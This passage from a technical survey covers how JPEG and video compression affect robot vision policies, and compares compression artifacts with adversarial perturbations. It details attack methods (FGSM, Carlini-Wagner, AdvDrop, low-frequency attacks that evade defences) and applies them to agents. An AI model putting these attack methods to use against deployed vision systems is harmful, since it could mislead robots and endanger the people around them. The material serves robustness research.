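By libjpeg-turbo's formula, the quantization steps are about four times as wide at quality 80 as at 95. Anyone who needs the actual quality setting should read it from the running robot and log it, since ROS lets users change it while the system runs. A JPEG file contains its own quantization tables, from which one can tell how coarsely the last encoder rounded, but not what any earlier encoder did.

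Robots on wireless networks often send video instead. Clearpath's H.264 settings allow one megabit per second, with a key frame every 15 frames. At 30 frames a second, damage from a lost packet should last about half a second at most, far less than at x264's default. A 640-by-480 camera gets 0.11 bits per pixel, which is tight even though H.264 needs far fewer bits than JPEG for the same quality. The bit rate does not rise when more of the picture changes, so the encoder has to round more coarsely, and frames tend to be worst while the robot is moving fast. Clearpath limits this coarseness by capping the quantization parameter at 40.

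### Decoding and resizing

*SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment systems, attributes the small differences between JPEG decoders partly to libraries that use fast approximations of the inverse DCT. Colour conversion also introduces differences, because many hardware decoders output NV12, a format with 4:2:0 colour, which a later step must convert to RGB.

The frame must then fit the network's input. *OpenVLA* (2024), an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters, is a well-documented example. PyTorch's *OpenVLAImagePreprocessor* reproduces the steps that a later version of the model applies in evaluation. It compresses the frame as a JPEG, at quality 95 by default, and decodes it. It then shrinks the result to 224 by 224 pixels with a Lanczos filter, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones and can add faint ripples beside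 sharp edges. An optional last step keeps only the central 90% of the area, which removes nearly six pixels from each side, and enlarges it to full size.

Resizing also changes the spacing of compression traces. When a 256-pixel frame shrinks to 224, JPEG's 8-pixel blocks become 7 pixels wide, and the crop stretches them to about 7.4. A detector that looks for a grid every eight pixels would miss these blocks.

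The order of compression and resizing also matters. If a 640-pixel frame is shrunk to 224 after compression, each new pixel combines nearly three old ones in each direction, and some of the compression errors cancel. If the frame is shrunk first, the encoder's blocks stay at full size and each covers more of the scene. Kim and colleagues compressed frames that were already only 256 by 256 pixels, then applied the model's own preprocessing.

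### The second route: stored training data

A policy can also learn from compressed frames when the robot itself doesn't compress them. Camera recordings are so large that people who share them nearly always want to shrink them. *Scaling robotics datasets with video encoding* (Hugging Face, 2024) reports that robotics researchers had mostly stored frames as separate PNG images, which are lossless, because video took too long to load. Faster loading has since made video practical, and LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning software, now saves each camera stream as MP4 video by default. *The physical-AI data loop* (2026) counts 60,000 robotics datasets on Hugging Face in mid-2026, up from 1,000 in early 2025.

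Video compression can greatly reduce the size of a robot dataset. Hugging Face's *LIBERO*, a guide to a popular set of simulated robot tasks, offers the same 273,465 time steps from two 256-by-256 cameras as either PNG images or video. The PNG version takes 69.9 gigabytes (about 15.6 bits per pixel), while the video version takes 1.9 gigabytes (about 0.4 bits per pixel). Hugging Face recommends the video version and describes the re-encoding as "slightly lossy".

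*Tune it your way* lists LeRobot's default settings as the AV1 codec, 4:2:0 colour, a key frame every second frame, and a quality setting of 30, where higher numbers mean more loss. Users have been able to change all of these since version 0.6.0, so two LeRobot datasets may differ considerably in quality. Frames stored as PNG may also contain compression artifacts, because PNG preserves any damage the frames already had.

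Compressing stored training images creates a mismatch when the live images are not compressed in the same way. In Hugging Face's LIBERO instructions, the simulator sends frames to the policy without re-encoding them, so a policy trained on the video version of the dataset learns from frames with compression artifacts and then acts on clean ones. The same mismatch occurs on a real robot if the recording software compresses the stored copy but the policy receives frames straight from the camera. The opposite mismatch occurs when a policy learns from uncompressed simulator images and then controls a robot whose camera images are compressed for transmission over a slow network.

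OpenVLA's developers dealt with the problem by compressing the test images too. In a public copy of their evaluation code, *libero_utils.py* encodes each simulator frame as a JPEG and immediately decodes it, "as done in RLDS dataset builder" (RLDS is the format of the training data). According to a comment, this is done so that the images match those seen in training. *openvla_utils.py* copies the training crop for the same reason. If a researcher moves OpenVLA to another evaluation program and leaves out the JPEG step, the test images will differ slightly from the training images. An experiment that adds compression to the already compressed frames compares images compressed once with images compressed twice.

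Double compression may already be present in the training data. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled from many robots. A script for reducing the size of that collection, *rlds dataset mod*, shrinks images to at most 336 pixels and saves them as JPEG. If the original recording was a JPEG of the same size, with the same quantization tables and block grid, the second compression does little further damage. If the image was resized, the old blocks no longer line up with the new ones, and rounding adds new errors.

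Video decoding libraries can also introduce small differences. *Backend Performance Comparison for Different VCodecs*, an undated comparison, decoded the same LeRobot data with two libraries. For H.265 video, the typical error works out to 5.3 brightness levels out of 255 with one library and 4.7 with the other. The H.265 standard requires all decoders to produce identical frames, so the gap probably arises after decoding, perhaps in the conversion to RGB. For AV1 video, the two libraries had nearly equal errors.

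These pixel measurements don't show how well a robot performs. LeRobot's original *video benchmark* describes the success rate of a policy retrained on compressed video as the best measure of an encoding and the hardest to obtain, but lists it as "not available".

### How much small mismatches matter

The most careful measurements of these effects predate 2025 and concern networks that label or locate objects. Cidon and colleagues fixed five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room, displayed pictures of bottles and bags, and ran one small classifier on all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, the classifier was right about at least one phone's photograph and clearly wrong about another's, a result the researchers call *unstable*.

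They then varied one cause at a time. The first three tests used raw photographs from two of the phones, and the last used a fixed set of image files on five other phones.

| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy | Unstable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85, 50) | 3 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Software standing in for the ISP (ImageMagick, Photoshop) | 2 | 50.0–54.8% | 14.11% |
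| Phone processor and operating system | 5 | – | 0.64% |

The classifier scored slightly higher at quality 50 than at quality 100, although many individual answers had changed. New errors don't lower the average if enough other answers improve. The effect of the ISP software is more striking because that test compared only two versions, and comparing more versions gives more chances for disagreement. Moving an agent to a new camera may therefore cause more trouble than changing its JPEG quality.

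The small effect in the last row came from JPEG decoding. Two of the five phones decoded the files to slightly different pixels, and the disagreement disappeared with PNG files.

The classifier already had little confidence in its answers for most of the unstable pictures. One answer changed from "water bottle" to "bubble" between two photographs taken about a second apart by the same untouched phone. Compression is one of many small disturbances that can change the answer when confidence is low.

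*SysNoise* measured the effects of software more broadly by training more than 20 classifiers with one decoder and one resizing method, then swapping these for others. ResNet-50, a standard network with 76.4% accuracy, lost 1.0 percentage point on average with a different decoder and 0.8 with a different resizing method. All the tested mismatches combined, including some in the network's own arithmetic, lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points. A tiny network for microcontrollers lost 9.3 points with the worst resizing method alone. A similar earlier benchmark, *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), stored its processed images as arrays of numbers instead of JPEG files to keep the comparison reproducible.

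Changing the decoder had almost no effect on networks that locate objects, which is mildly reassuring for robots. But adversarial training made classifiers more sensitive to changes in decoder and resizing method, which supports the suspicion that accidental and deliberate damage need different protection.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to agents. A classifier's label is scored as right or wrong, whereas a slightly altered frame may move an agent's joint command by only a harmless fraction of a degree. However, an agent in a closed loop encounters the mismatch at every step.

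### Lost information and unfamiliar traces

A changed image can lower a network's performance because it has lost information the network needs, or because the network has not been trained to handle images of that kind. *SysNoise* separates these causes in one experiment, which trains ResNet-50 on images shrunk by either bilinear or nearest-neighbour resizing and tests it on both. Bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels and ignores the rest, which discards detail and leaves jagged edges.

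| | Tested on bilinear | Tested on nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on bilinear | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Trained on nearest-neighbour | 74.9% | 76.0% |

Let $A(i,j)$ be the accuracy of a network trained on images of type $i$ and tested on type $j$, with $c$ for the cleaner type and $d$ for the damaged one. The loss from switching to damaged images splits into two parts:

$$A(c,c)-A(c,d) = \underbrace{A(c,c)-A(d,d)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{A(d,d)-A(c,d)}_{\text{unfamiliarity}}$$

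Here, training on the damaged images recovers 3.8 of the 4.4 points lost, leaving a loss of 0.6, so nearly nine tenths of the harm came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images. The network trained on jagged images also did 1.1 points worse on the smoother ones, so cleaner images can worsen the performance of a model trained on damaged ones.

Retraining recovered an even larger share of the loss caused by changing the JPEG decoder, reducing it from 1.1 points to 0.1. Picking a decoder at random during training also closed the gap, with accuracies between 76.4% and 76.5% on all three decoders tested.

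The split is only an estimate, since damaged images may also be harder to learn from, and a larger network or more data might recover more. Heavy compression can also destroy much more than a change of resizing method. Suppose two bottles differ only in a faint, finely striped label, and JPEG at quality 10 erases the stripes. Both scenes then decode to the same image $\hat{x}$, so the policy draws its action from the same distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{x})$. If it reaches for the left shelf with probability $p$, and the left shelf is correct for only one bottle, it succeeds with probability $p$ for that bottle and $1-p$ for the other. The average is one half however the policy is trained, and only a better image, another camera or an earlier frame could raise it.

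Both kinds of harm affect a policy trained on clean frames and tested on compressed ones, and its success rate alone does not show how much each contributes. To separate them, an experimenter has to train a second policy on frames compressed with the same codec at the same setting.

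## How DCT artifacts differ from adversarial noise

Adversarial noise can do more harm than ordinary compression error even when it is much weaker, because an attacker computes it from the target network. Researchers first developed the standard methods for image classifiers and later adapted them to agents.

### How attackers compute a perturbation

Training changes a network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to raise the loss. The simplest way is the *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

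$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $J$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each value is positive or negative, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss.

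The *fast gradient method* is a more general version. In the form that Korkmaz gives, each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x, y)\|_p}$$

The denominator is the gradient's length, which for $p = 2$ is the square root of the sum of squares, so the whole change has length $\epsilon$. Suppose the gradient at three pixels is 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02. The sign method changes them by $\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The version with $p = 2$ changes them by $0.98\epsilon$, $-0.20\epsilon$ and $0.04\epsilon$, so most of the change falls on the pixel with the largest gradient.

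Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each pixel of a photograph by about one brightness level out of 255, which changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. When they shifted pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate of a linear classifier distinguishing handwritten 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

The fast gradient method fixes the size of the change and seeks as much harm as possible. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the harm and seek the smallest change that causes it:

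$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x, x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The perturbation is $\delta$, and $D$ measures the distance between the original and the altered image. $C$ gives the network's label for an image, and $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The last condition keeps all $n$ pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For $D$, Carlini and Wagner use the number of changed pixels ($L_0$), the square root of the summed squared changes ($L_2$) or the largest change to any pixel ($L_\infty$).

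The condition on the label is hard to handle directly, so they replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$ on the altered image $x' = x + \delta$. The difference inside $f$ is the highest score among the other labels minus the score for $t$, so it is negative when $t$ has the highest score. The constant $c$ sets how much the attack's success counts relative to the size of $\delta$, and $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the attacker seeks for $t$.

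This search takes longer than a single gradient step but finds smaller perturbations. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made the classifier Inception v3 mislabel images by changing only the last bit of each pixel value. Perturbations this small can disappear when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers for storage, so Carlini and Wagner checked their attacks after rounding.

An agent has no correct label for each frame, but it does have a preferred action. Korkmaz therefore rewrites the Carlini-Wagner problem for agents that score each available action:

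$$\min_{\hat s}\; \|\hat s - s\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_a Q(s,a) \neq \arg\max_a Q(\hat s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the true observation and $\hat s$ is the altered one, which must lie within a set distance of $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the total reward that follows action $a$. The attack succeeds on a frame when the preferred action changes, but one changed action may not reduce the agent's total reward. A robot arm with continuous movements has no list of actions to compare, so an attacker would need another objective, such as shifting the movement as far as possible.

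### A linear example

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can have a large effect because a network adds up the pixels' contributions, and the small changes can add up to a large change in the total.

Programs that play Atari games commonly take greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, which gives them 7,056 inputs. Suppose an agent with these inputs moves left whenever the score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ is positive, where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and each weight $w_i$ is either $+m$ or $-m$. Suppose also that every pixel then changes by $+e$ or $-e$.

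An attacker who knows the weights picks each sign so that every pixel pushes the score the same way. The score shifts by

$$7{,}056 \times me.$$

If the signs are random, each pixel contributes $+me$ or $-me$ with equal probability. The contributions average zero and their variances add, so the typical shift (the standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{7{,}056}\times me = 84\,me.$$

The worst-case shift in the score is 84 times the typical shift from random signs, though every pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. The probability that random signs shift the score even half as far as the worst case in a given direction is below 1 in $10^{383}$. In general, the ratio of the worst-case shift to the typical one is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values, so it grows with resolution. For OpenVLA's colour input of 224 by 224 pixels, it is 388.

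Suppose $m = 1$ and the score is 1,000. The attacker can reverse the agent's decision by changing 1,001 of the 7,056 pixels by one brightness level each. Random noise must change every pixel by about 12 levels for its typical shift in the score to reach 1,000.

Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar gap in training. Their network for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Adversarial training cut this error rate to 17.9%. Training on images with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel only cut it to 86.2%, so random noise of the same size gave almost no protection.

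Real networks are not linear, and the evidence is mixed on how well this example describes them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's response bends more often along the fast gradient direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. However, Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's score rose in nearly a straight line between an image and its adversarial version. Both findings can be true if the bends are numerous but slight. The addition argument requires only that the overall trend be roughly straight.

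### Where compression error falls

Compression shifts the same linear score by $\sum_i w_i(\hat x_i - x_i)$, where $\hat x$ is the decoded image. This differs from both cases above because the image and the codec determine the error, so its signs are neither random nor chosen based on the weights.

The block of pixels with the cup's edge shows what can happen. At quality 10, the errors along each row are +2, −7, −7, +13, −17, +3, +3 and −6 brightness levels. Consider two simple scores, each summed over the block's eight rows:

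| Score | Before compression | After compression | Typical shift if the same errors had random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth pixel minus fourth | 480 | 240 | 61 |
| Seventh pixel minus sixth | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Compression halves the first score, which detects the cup's edge. An attacker who could choose the signs of the errors at those pixels, but not their sizes, could not have lowered the score further. Compression does not change the second score, which compares two pixels on the plain wall.

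The DCT makes the general rule visible. It preserves sums of products, so the shift also equals $\sum_k W_k E_k$, where $W_k$ are the DCT coefficients of the weights and $E_k$ the rounding errors. Each error is at most half a quantization step $Q_k$ with ordinary rounding, so, before the decoder rounds and clamps the pixels,

$$\Big|\sum_k W_k E_k\Big| \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |W_k|\,Q_k.$$

The shift reaches this limit only if every coefficient lies halfway between two multiples of its quantization step and rounds in the harmful direction. An attacker can try to arrange this, but in ordinary compression it would happen only by chance. Compression still often damages scores that respond to edges more than random noise does, because its errors occur at the edges and tend to weaken them. When these errors repeat from frame to frame, they do not average out.

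### Knowledge, size and timing

An adversarial change depends on the policy as well as the image, so an attacker usually needs a lot of knowledge to compute it. Carlini and Wagner assume full access to the network's structure and parameters. Korkmaz adds that an attacker targeting an agent must also be able to alter its observations in real time, often with heavy computation for each frame. Compression produces DCT artifacts without knowledge of the policy, real-time access to the agent's observations, or heavy computation.

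Adversarial perturbations often *transfer*, meaning that a perturbation computed on one network also misleads another, so an attacker does not always need access to the target network. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on digits, perturbations computed on an ordinary network caused 19.6% errors on an adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by perturbations computed on that network itself. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% errors on the ordinary one, compared with 89.4% for perturbations computed on the ordinary network itself. Carlini and Wagner improved transfer by raising $\kappa$, which made the wrong label win by a wide margin on the first network.

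Every network that reads a compressed stream receives the same damaged image, but damage that harms one network may not harm another, since one may rely on texture that the other does not use.

Compression errors and adversarial perturbations can be similar in size. In attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, let each pixel value change by up to 4 levels out of 255. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, allowed 16, the limit in a 2017 competition, and 32 for attacks aimed at a specific wrong label. In the cup block, the largest compression error is 4 levels at quality 50 and 17 at quality 10. However, compression sets a step size for each frequency rather than a fixed limit per pixel. It may leave a pixel in a flat area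 unchanged, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes pixels in flat areas and at sharp edges alike.

Compression errors tend to repeat while the scene stays still. An attacker can instead compute a new perturbation for every frame or attack only a few well-chosen frames, as in earlier studies that Korkmaz cites. However, other work in that review found harmful perturbation directions that many states, games and learning algorithms share. A single fixed pattern might therefore work for a whole episode, so a pattern that repeats from frame to frame could still be an attack.

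### Fourier sensitivity maps

Much of what researchers believe about frequency and robustness goes back to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). The paper showed that networks can classify images using detail that people barely notice. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only the high frequencies got more than 50% right, although the filtered photographs look almost blank. Networks that received only the lowest frequencies, which look like blobs of colour, got more than 30% right.

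Next they measured sensitivity one frequency at a time. For each frequency $(i,j)$ they built a pattern $U_{i,j}$ that contains that wave alone, scaled to an $L_2$ length of 1, and added it to test images:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

$X$ is the original image, $v$ sets the strength of the wave, and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. The wave was applied to each colour channel separately, and the network's error rate was recorded. A *Fourier sensitivity map* shows these error rates as colours on a grid, with low frequencies in the centre and high ones towards the edges.

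On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, adversarial training made a network much more robust to high-frequency noise than ordinary training did, but somewhat less robust to noise at the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, had the same effect. When Yin and colleagues added noise at only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two. They concluded that both training methods make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. Noise augmentation produced a similar shift on ImageNet.

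At strength 24, some single waves raised the error rate on ImageNet above 90%, though a person could still recognize the pictures. At strength 15.7, accuracy could fall below 30%. Anyone can add such a wave without access to the network. But the changes are large. A wave of strength 24 changes a typical pixel value in a 224-pixel image by about 27 levels, roughly three times the typical error in the cup block at quality 10.

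Yin and colleagues also tested the networks on ordinary corruptions. They trained and tested two of the networks only on filtered images. Their JPEG results, averaged over five severity levels, suggest that compression is not simply high-frequency damage.

| Training or filter | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, JPEG | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 80.1% | 76.2% | 66.3% |
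| Noise augmentation | 93.7% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 85.4% | – | – |
| Low frequencies only | 92.4% | 84.1% | 70.8% | 56.9% |
| High frequencies only | 93.8% | 64.0% | 75.0% | 63.9% |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the idea, since networks that relied on low frequencies lost the least. But on ImageNet, the network restricted to low frequencies lost 13.9 points, while the ordinary network lost 9.9. The restricted network's filter kept only frequencies below about 0.1 cycles per pixel. JPEG also causes errors in that range when it rounds block averages, which may explain the loss.

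*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* gives similar evidence from 25 ImageNet categories. JPEG compression lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10.5 points. The loss fell to 8.3 points when training pushed the network towards low frequencies and to 8.7 when it pushed the network towards high ones. Since both helped about equally, the frequencies a network relies on are a poor guide to how well it will handle compression. Adversarial training reduced the loss to 2.8 points, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.8 points. It can therefore protect a classifier against heavy JPEG damage, even though it increased sensitivity to small decoder mismatches in the SysNoise benchmark.

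Training a network on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies is not enough to prepare it for that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy in the thickest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a normally trained network. Fog has a spatial structure that the noise lacked. JPEG's blocks and ripples are also spatially structured, so training on noise with JPEG's spectrum might prepare a network poorly for JPEG.

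### Is adversarial noise high-frequency?

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) supports the common view that adversarial noise is mainly high-frequency. It argues that attacks mainly use high frequencies because ordinary networks rely on them, while robust networks rely on low frequencies. If this were generally true, a spectrum could help distinguish an attack from a blur, and removing fine detail would be a promising defence.

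Yin and colleagues had already found that perturbations against their ordinary network were spread almost evenly over all frequencies. These perturbations looked high-frequency only by comparison with natural images, which have most of their energy at low frequencies. Perturbations against the adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues also warned that the spectrum depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation.

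Maiya and colleagues then showed that the frequencies of adversarial noise depend on the dataset. They applied the DCT to the gradients that guide an attack and averaged the results over many images. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the strongest coefficients were at high frequencies. For ImageNet and a reduced version of it, they were at low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training. The pattern held for a second network design, for resized images and for a different limit on the perturbation. It also appeared when they restricted attacks to one frequency at a time.

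Maiya and colleagues divided the 64 frequencies of an 8-by-8 DCT into four bands and randomly deleted 90% of the lowest band during training. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 35 on ImageNet. This suggests that networks for larger photographs depend far more on low frequencies, so an attacker has more to gain by changing them. The common view that adversarial noise is high-frequency probably owes much to the wide use of CIFAR-10 in early experiments. Robot camera images are more like ImageNet photographs than CIFAR-10 images.

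Sharma and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with perturbations limited to low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT frequencies, using the same number of frequencies in most comparisons. The low-frequency attacks always worked best of the four. Against an ordinary network they did worse than unrestricted attacks, as expected, since a restriction can only remove options. Against an adversarially trained network they often did better, because they found a weakness sooner in a short search. The network's defences worked mainly against high-frequency noise and left it roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency noise as an undefended network.

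Low-frequency attacks also transferred better to defended networks, but not between undefended ones. However, people could see these perturbations at the 16-level limit. Maiya and colleagues reported that theirs, limited to 4 levels on ImageNet, were imperceptible.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* ties these results together. It measures a network's sensitivity at frequency $k$ as the share of its gradient's energy there:

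$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |F(u,v)|^2}$$

$F$ is the Fourier transform of the loss gradient with respect to the image, and $r(u,v)$ is the distance of a coefficient from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. The spectra of attacks closely matched these profiles, as expected, since common attacks follow the gradient. This explains why no single frequency range fits all adversarial noise. Ordinary ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies, while networks for photographs of house numbers were most sensitive to low ones. Networks trained on JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 pictures became more sensitive to low frequencies, so compressed training data may also change which frequencies a policy is vulnerable to.

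The frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its design. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another, was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, whereas Inception v3 was more sensitive to low ones. Vision-language models typically contain a vision transformer. They may also be sensitive to fine colour detail, since the optimized images of Chudoba and colleagues lost much of their effect under chroma subsampling. Those images were meant to help the models, but the method used to find them resembles an attacker's search for harmful pixels. An analysis of brightness frequencies alone may therefore miss part of what such models respond to.

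*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still describes the findings as contradictory and cites attacks that are stronger because they combine low and high frequencies. An attacker who knows that a defence checks one frequency range can use another. Frequency content is therefore weak evidence about whether someone has tampered with an image.

### Worst-case changes to DCT coefficients

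Some attacks alter the DCT coefficients that JPEG uses to represent an image. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks against worst-case changes to these coefficients, along with attacks that imitate fog, snow and other disturbances. Randomly chosen versions of these new distortions hardly affected the classifiers.

Kang and colleagues also tested networks on worst-case JPEG distortions. They scored each network by its accuracy at six attack strengths, relative to the best accuracy that training against the same attack could achieve, so a score of 100 means the two were equal. All eight networks without adversarial training scored 1.8 or 1.9 on the JPEG attack. By the paper's reference values, that is an average accuracy of about 1.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 100 categories. One of the eight used AugMix, a training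 method that mixes random image distortions, which raised the average score over six kinds of attack from 13.2 to 23.2 but left the JPEG score at 1.8.

The attacked images still contained enough information to recognize the objects in most cases. Networks trained against the JPEG attack reached 73% to 85% accuracy at the four weakest strengths. Good performance on ordinary JPEG images therefore doesn't mean a network is safe from an attacker who alters the same DCT coefficients.

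*AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) attacked a classifier by removing information instead of adding noise. The method rounds DCT coefficients as JPEG does, but it chooses the step sizes to mislead a particular network on a particular image. Each step size starts at 1 and can grow by at most 20, 60 or 100, depending on the setting. With these limits, the attack made ResNet-50 misclassify 98.6%, 99.9% and 100%, respectively, of 2,000 ImageNet photographs that it had originally classified correctly. The attack could also force a specific wrong answer in at least 97% of cases.

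For comparison, the standard JPEG table at quality 50 has steps from 10 to 121, and Cidon and colleagues' bottle-and-bag classifier was as accurate at that quality as at quality 100. The two experiments used different networks and pictures, but the contrast suggests that which details are removed matters more than how much is removed.

AdvDrop images also lack some of the usual signs of an attack. At the largest limit, their files were 36% smaller on average than the originals, while files with conventional adversarial noise grew. AdvDrop images were also closer to the originals than conventionally attacked images were, according to LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance based on a neural network's internal activations. Denoising helps little because the attack adds no noise.

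### Definitions and tendencies

AdvDrop's errors are both DCT artifacts and adversarial perturbations, so any difference that disappears in such a case cannot be part of the definition.

| Difference | Usual compression | Usual attack | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the change is chosen | By a rule for saving bits | By a search for model errors | Definition |
| Link to a model | None | Computed from the target or a similar model | Follows from the definition, except for some learned codecs |
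| Knowledge needed | None | Full access to a network | Tendency: some single waves work without access |
| Size | Set by quantization steps | Within a small budget | Tendency |
| Frequency | Detail lost, block edges added | Follows the model's sensitivity | Tendency |
| Place in the image | Around edges and textures | Anywhere | Tendency |
| Change over time | Repeats with the scene | At the attacker's choice | Tendency |
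| Transfer | Same damage for every model, varying harm | Often partial | Tendency |

Learned codecs are the exception in the second row. Kim and colleagues train a codec to preserve a robot's actions, so its errors depend on a model, as adversarial noise does, but the training steers those errors away from whatever would change the actions. In the linear example, this training would favor errors whose weighted sum is close to zero, while an attacker seeks the largest sum. A standard JPEG encoder falls between the two. It does not use the weights, and the damage it does depends on how much a policy relies on the details it removes.

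## Experiments on Atari agents

Korkmaz (2023) makes the most direct comparison of compression artifacts and adversarial noise in working agents. The experiments degrade the screen images of an Atari game while a trained agent plays, and measure how far the score falls. Korkmaz concludes that everyday image changes, including compression, can hurt an agent about as much as a computed attack, and that adversarial training makes agents more vulnerable to these everyday changes. The evidence for the second conclusion is much weaker than for the first.

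The agents learned with *double DQN*. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward that will follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. Picking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high, so double DQN lets one network choose the next action and another put a value on it. The games are BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot, and every figure averages ten runs.

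### Defining a sensitive direction

Korkmaz calls a change to the image a *high-sensitivity direction* if it is small to the eye and ruinous to the score. Let $\xi(s,\pi)$ be the change made to frame $s$ when policy $\pi$ is playing. Write $J(\pi)$ for the policy's expected discounted reward on clean frames and $J_\xi(\pi)$ for its reward on altered ones. The change qualifies, for chosen numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, if

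$$\mathcal{P}\big(s,\, s+\xi(s,\pi)\big) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_\xi(\pi) < \delta\, J(\pi),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a perceptual distance. With $\delta = 0.2$, for instance, the agent must lose more than four fifths of its reward.

This definition admits adversarial attacks because $\xi$ takes the policy as an input. In a stricter version, the change $\xi(s)$ may depend only on the frame and must harm every policy in some set. Any change that meets the stricter definition also meets the first one for each policy in that set. JPEG's errors depend only on the frame, because the encoder has no access to the policy.

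The perceptual distance is LPIPS. It feeds both frames to a network trained to recognize images and compares the network's internal activations:

$$\mathcal{P}(s,\hat s) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\| w_l \odot (\hat y^{\,l}_{s,hw} - \hat y^{\,l}_{\hat s,hw})\big\|_2^2$$

At layer $l$, the vector $\hat y^{\,l}_{s,hw}$ holds the activations at position $(h,w)$, rescaled to a standard length. Fixed weights $w_l$ make some channels count more than others. The formula averages the squared differences over each layer's $H_l \times W_l$ positions and sums these averages across layers, so identical frames have distance 0.

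Games have very different scoring systems, so Korkmaz converts scores into a normalized *impact*:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{min}}}$$

An impact of 0 means no harm, and 1 means the score has fallen to the game's minimum. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so an agent that averages 21 on clean frames and −19.4 on compressed ones has an impact of (21 + 19.4)/42 = 0.962.

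### Compression and a computed attack

The attack is the Carlini-Wagner search adapted for agents. It looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the agent prefer a different action. The compression condition adds blocking and ringing, which Korkmaz calls DCT artifacts.

| Game | Impact, attack | Impact, artifacts | LPIPS, attack | LPIPS, artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 ± 0.009 | 0.980 ± 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.024 |
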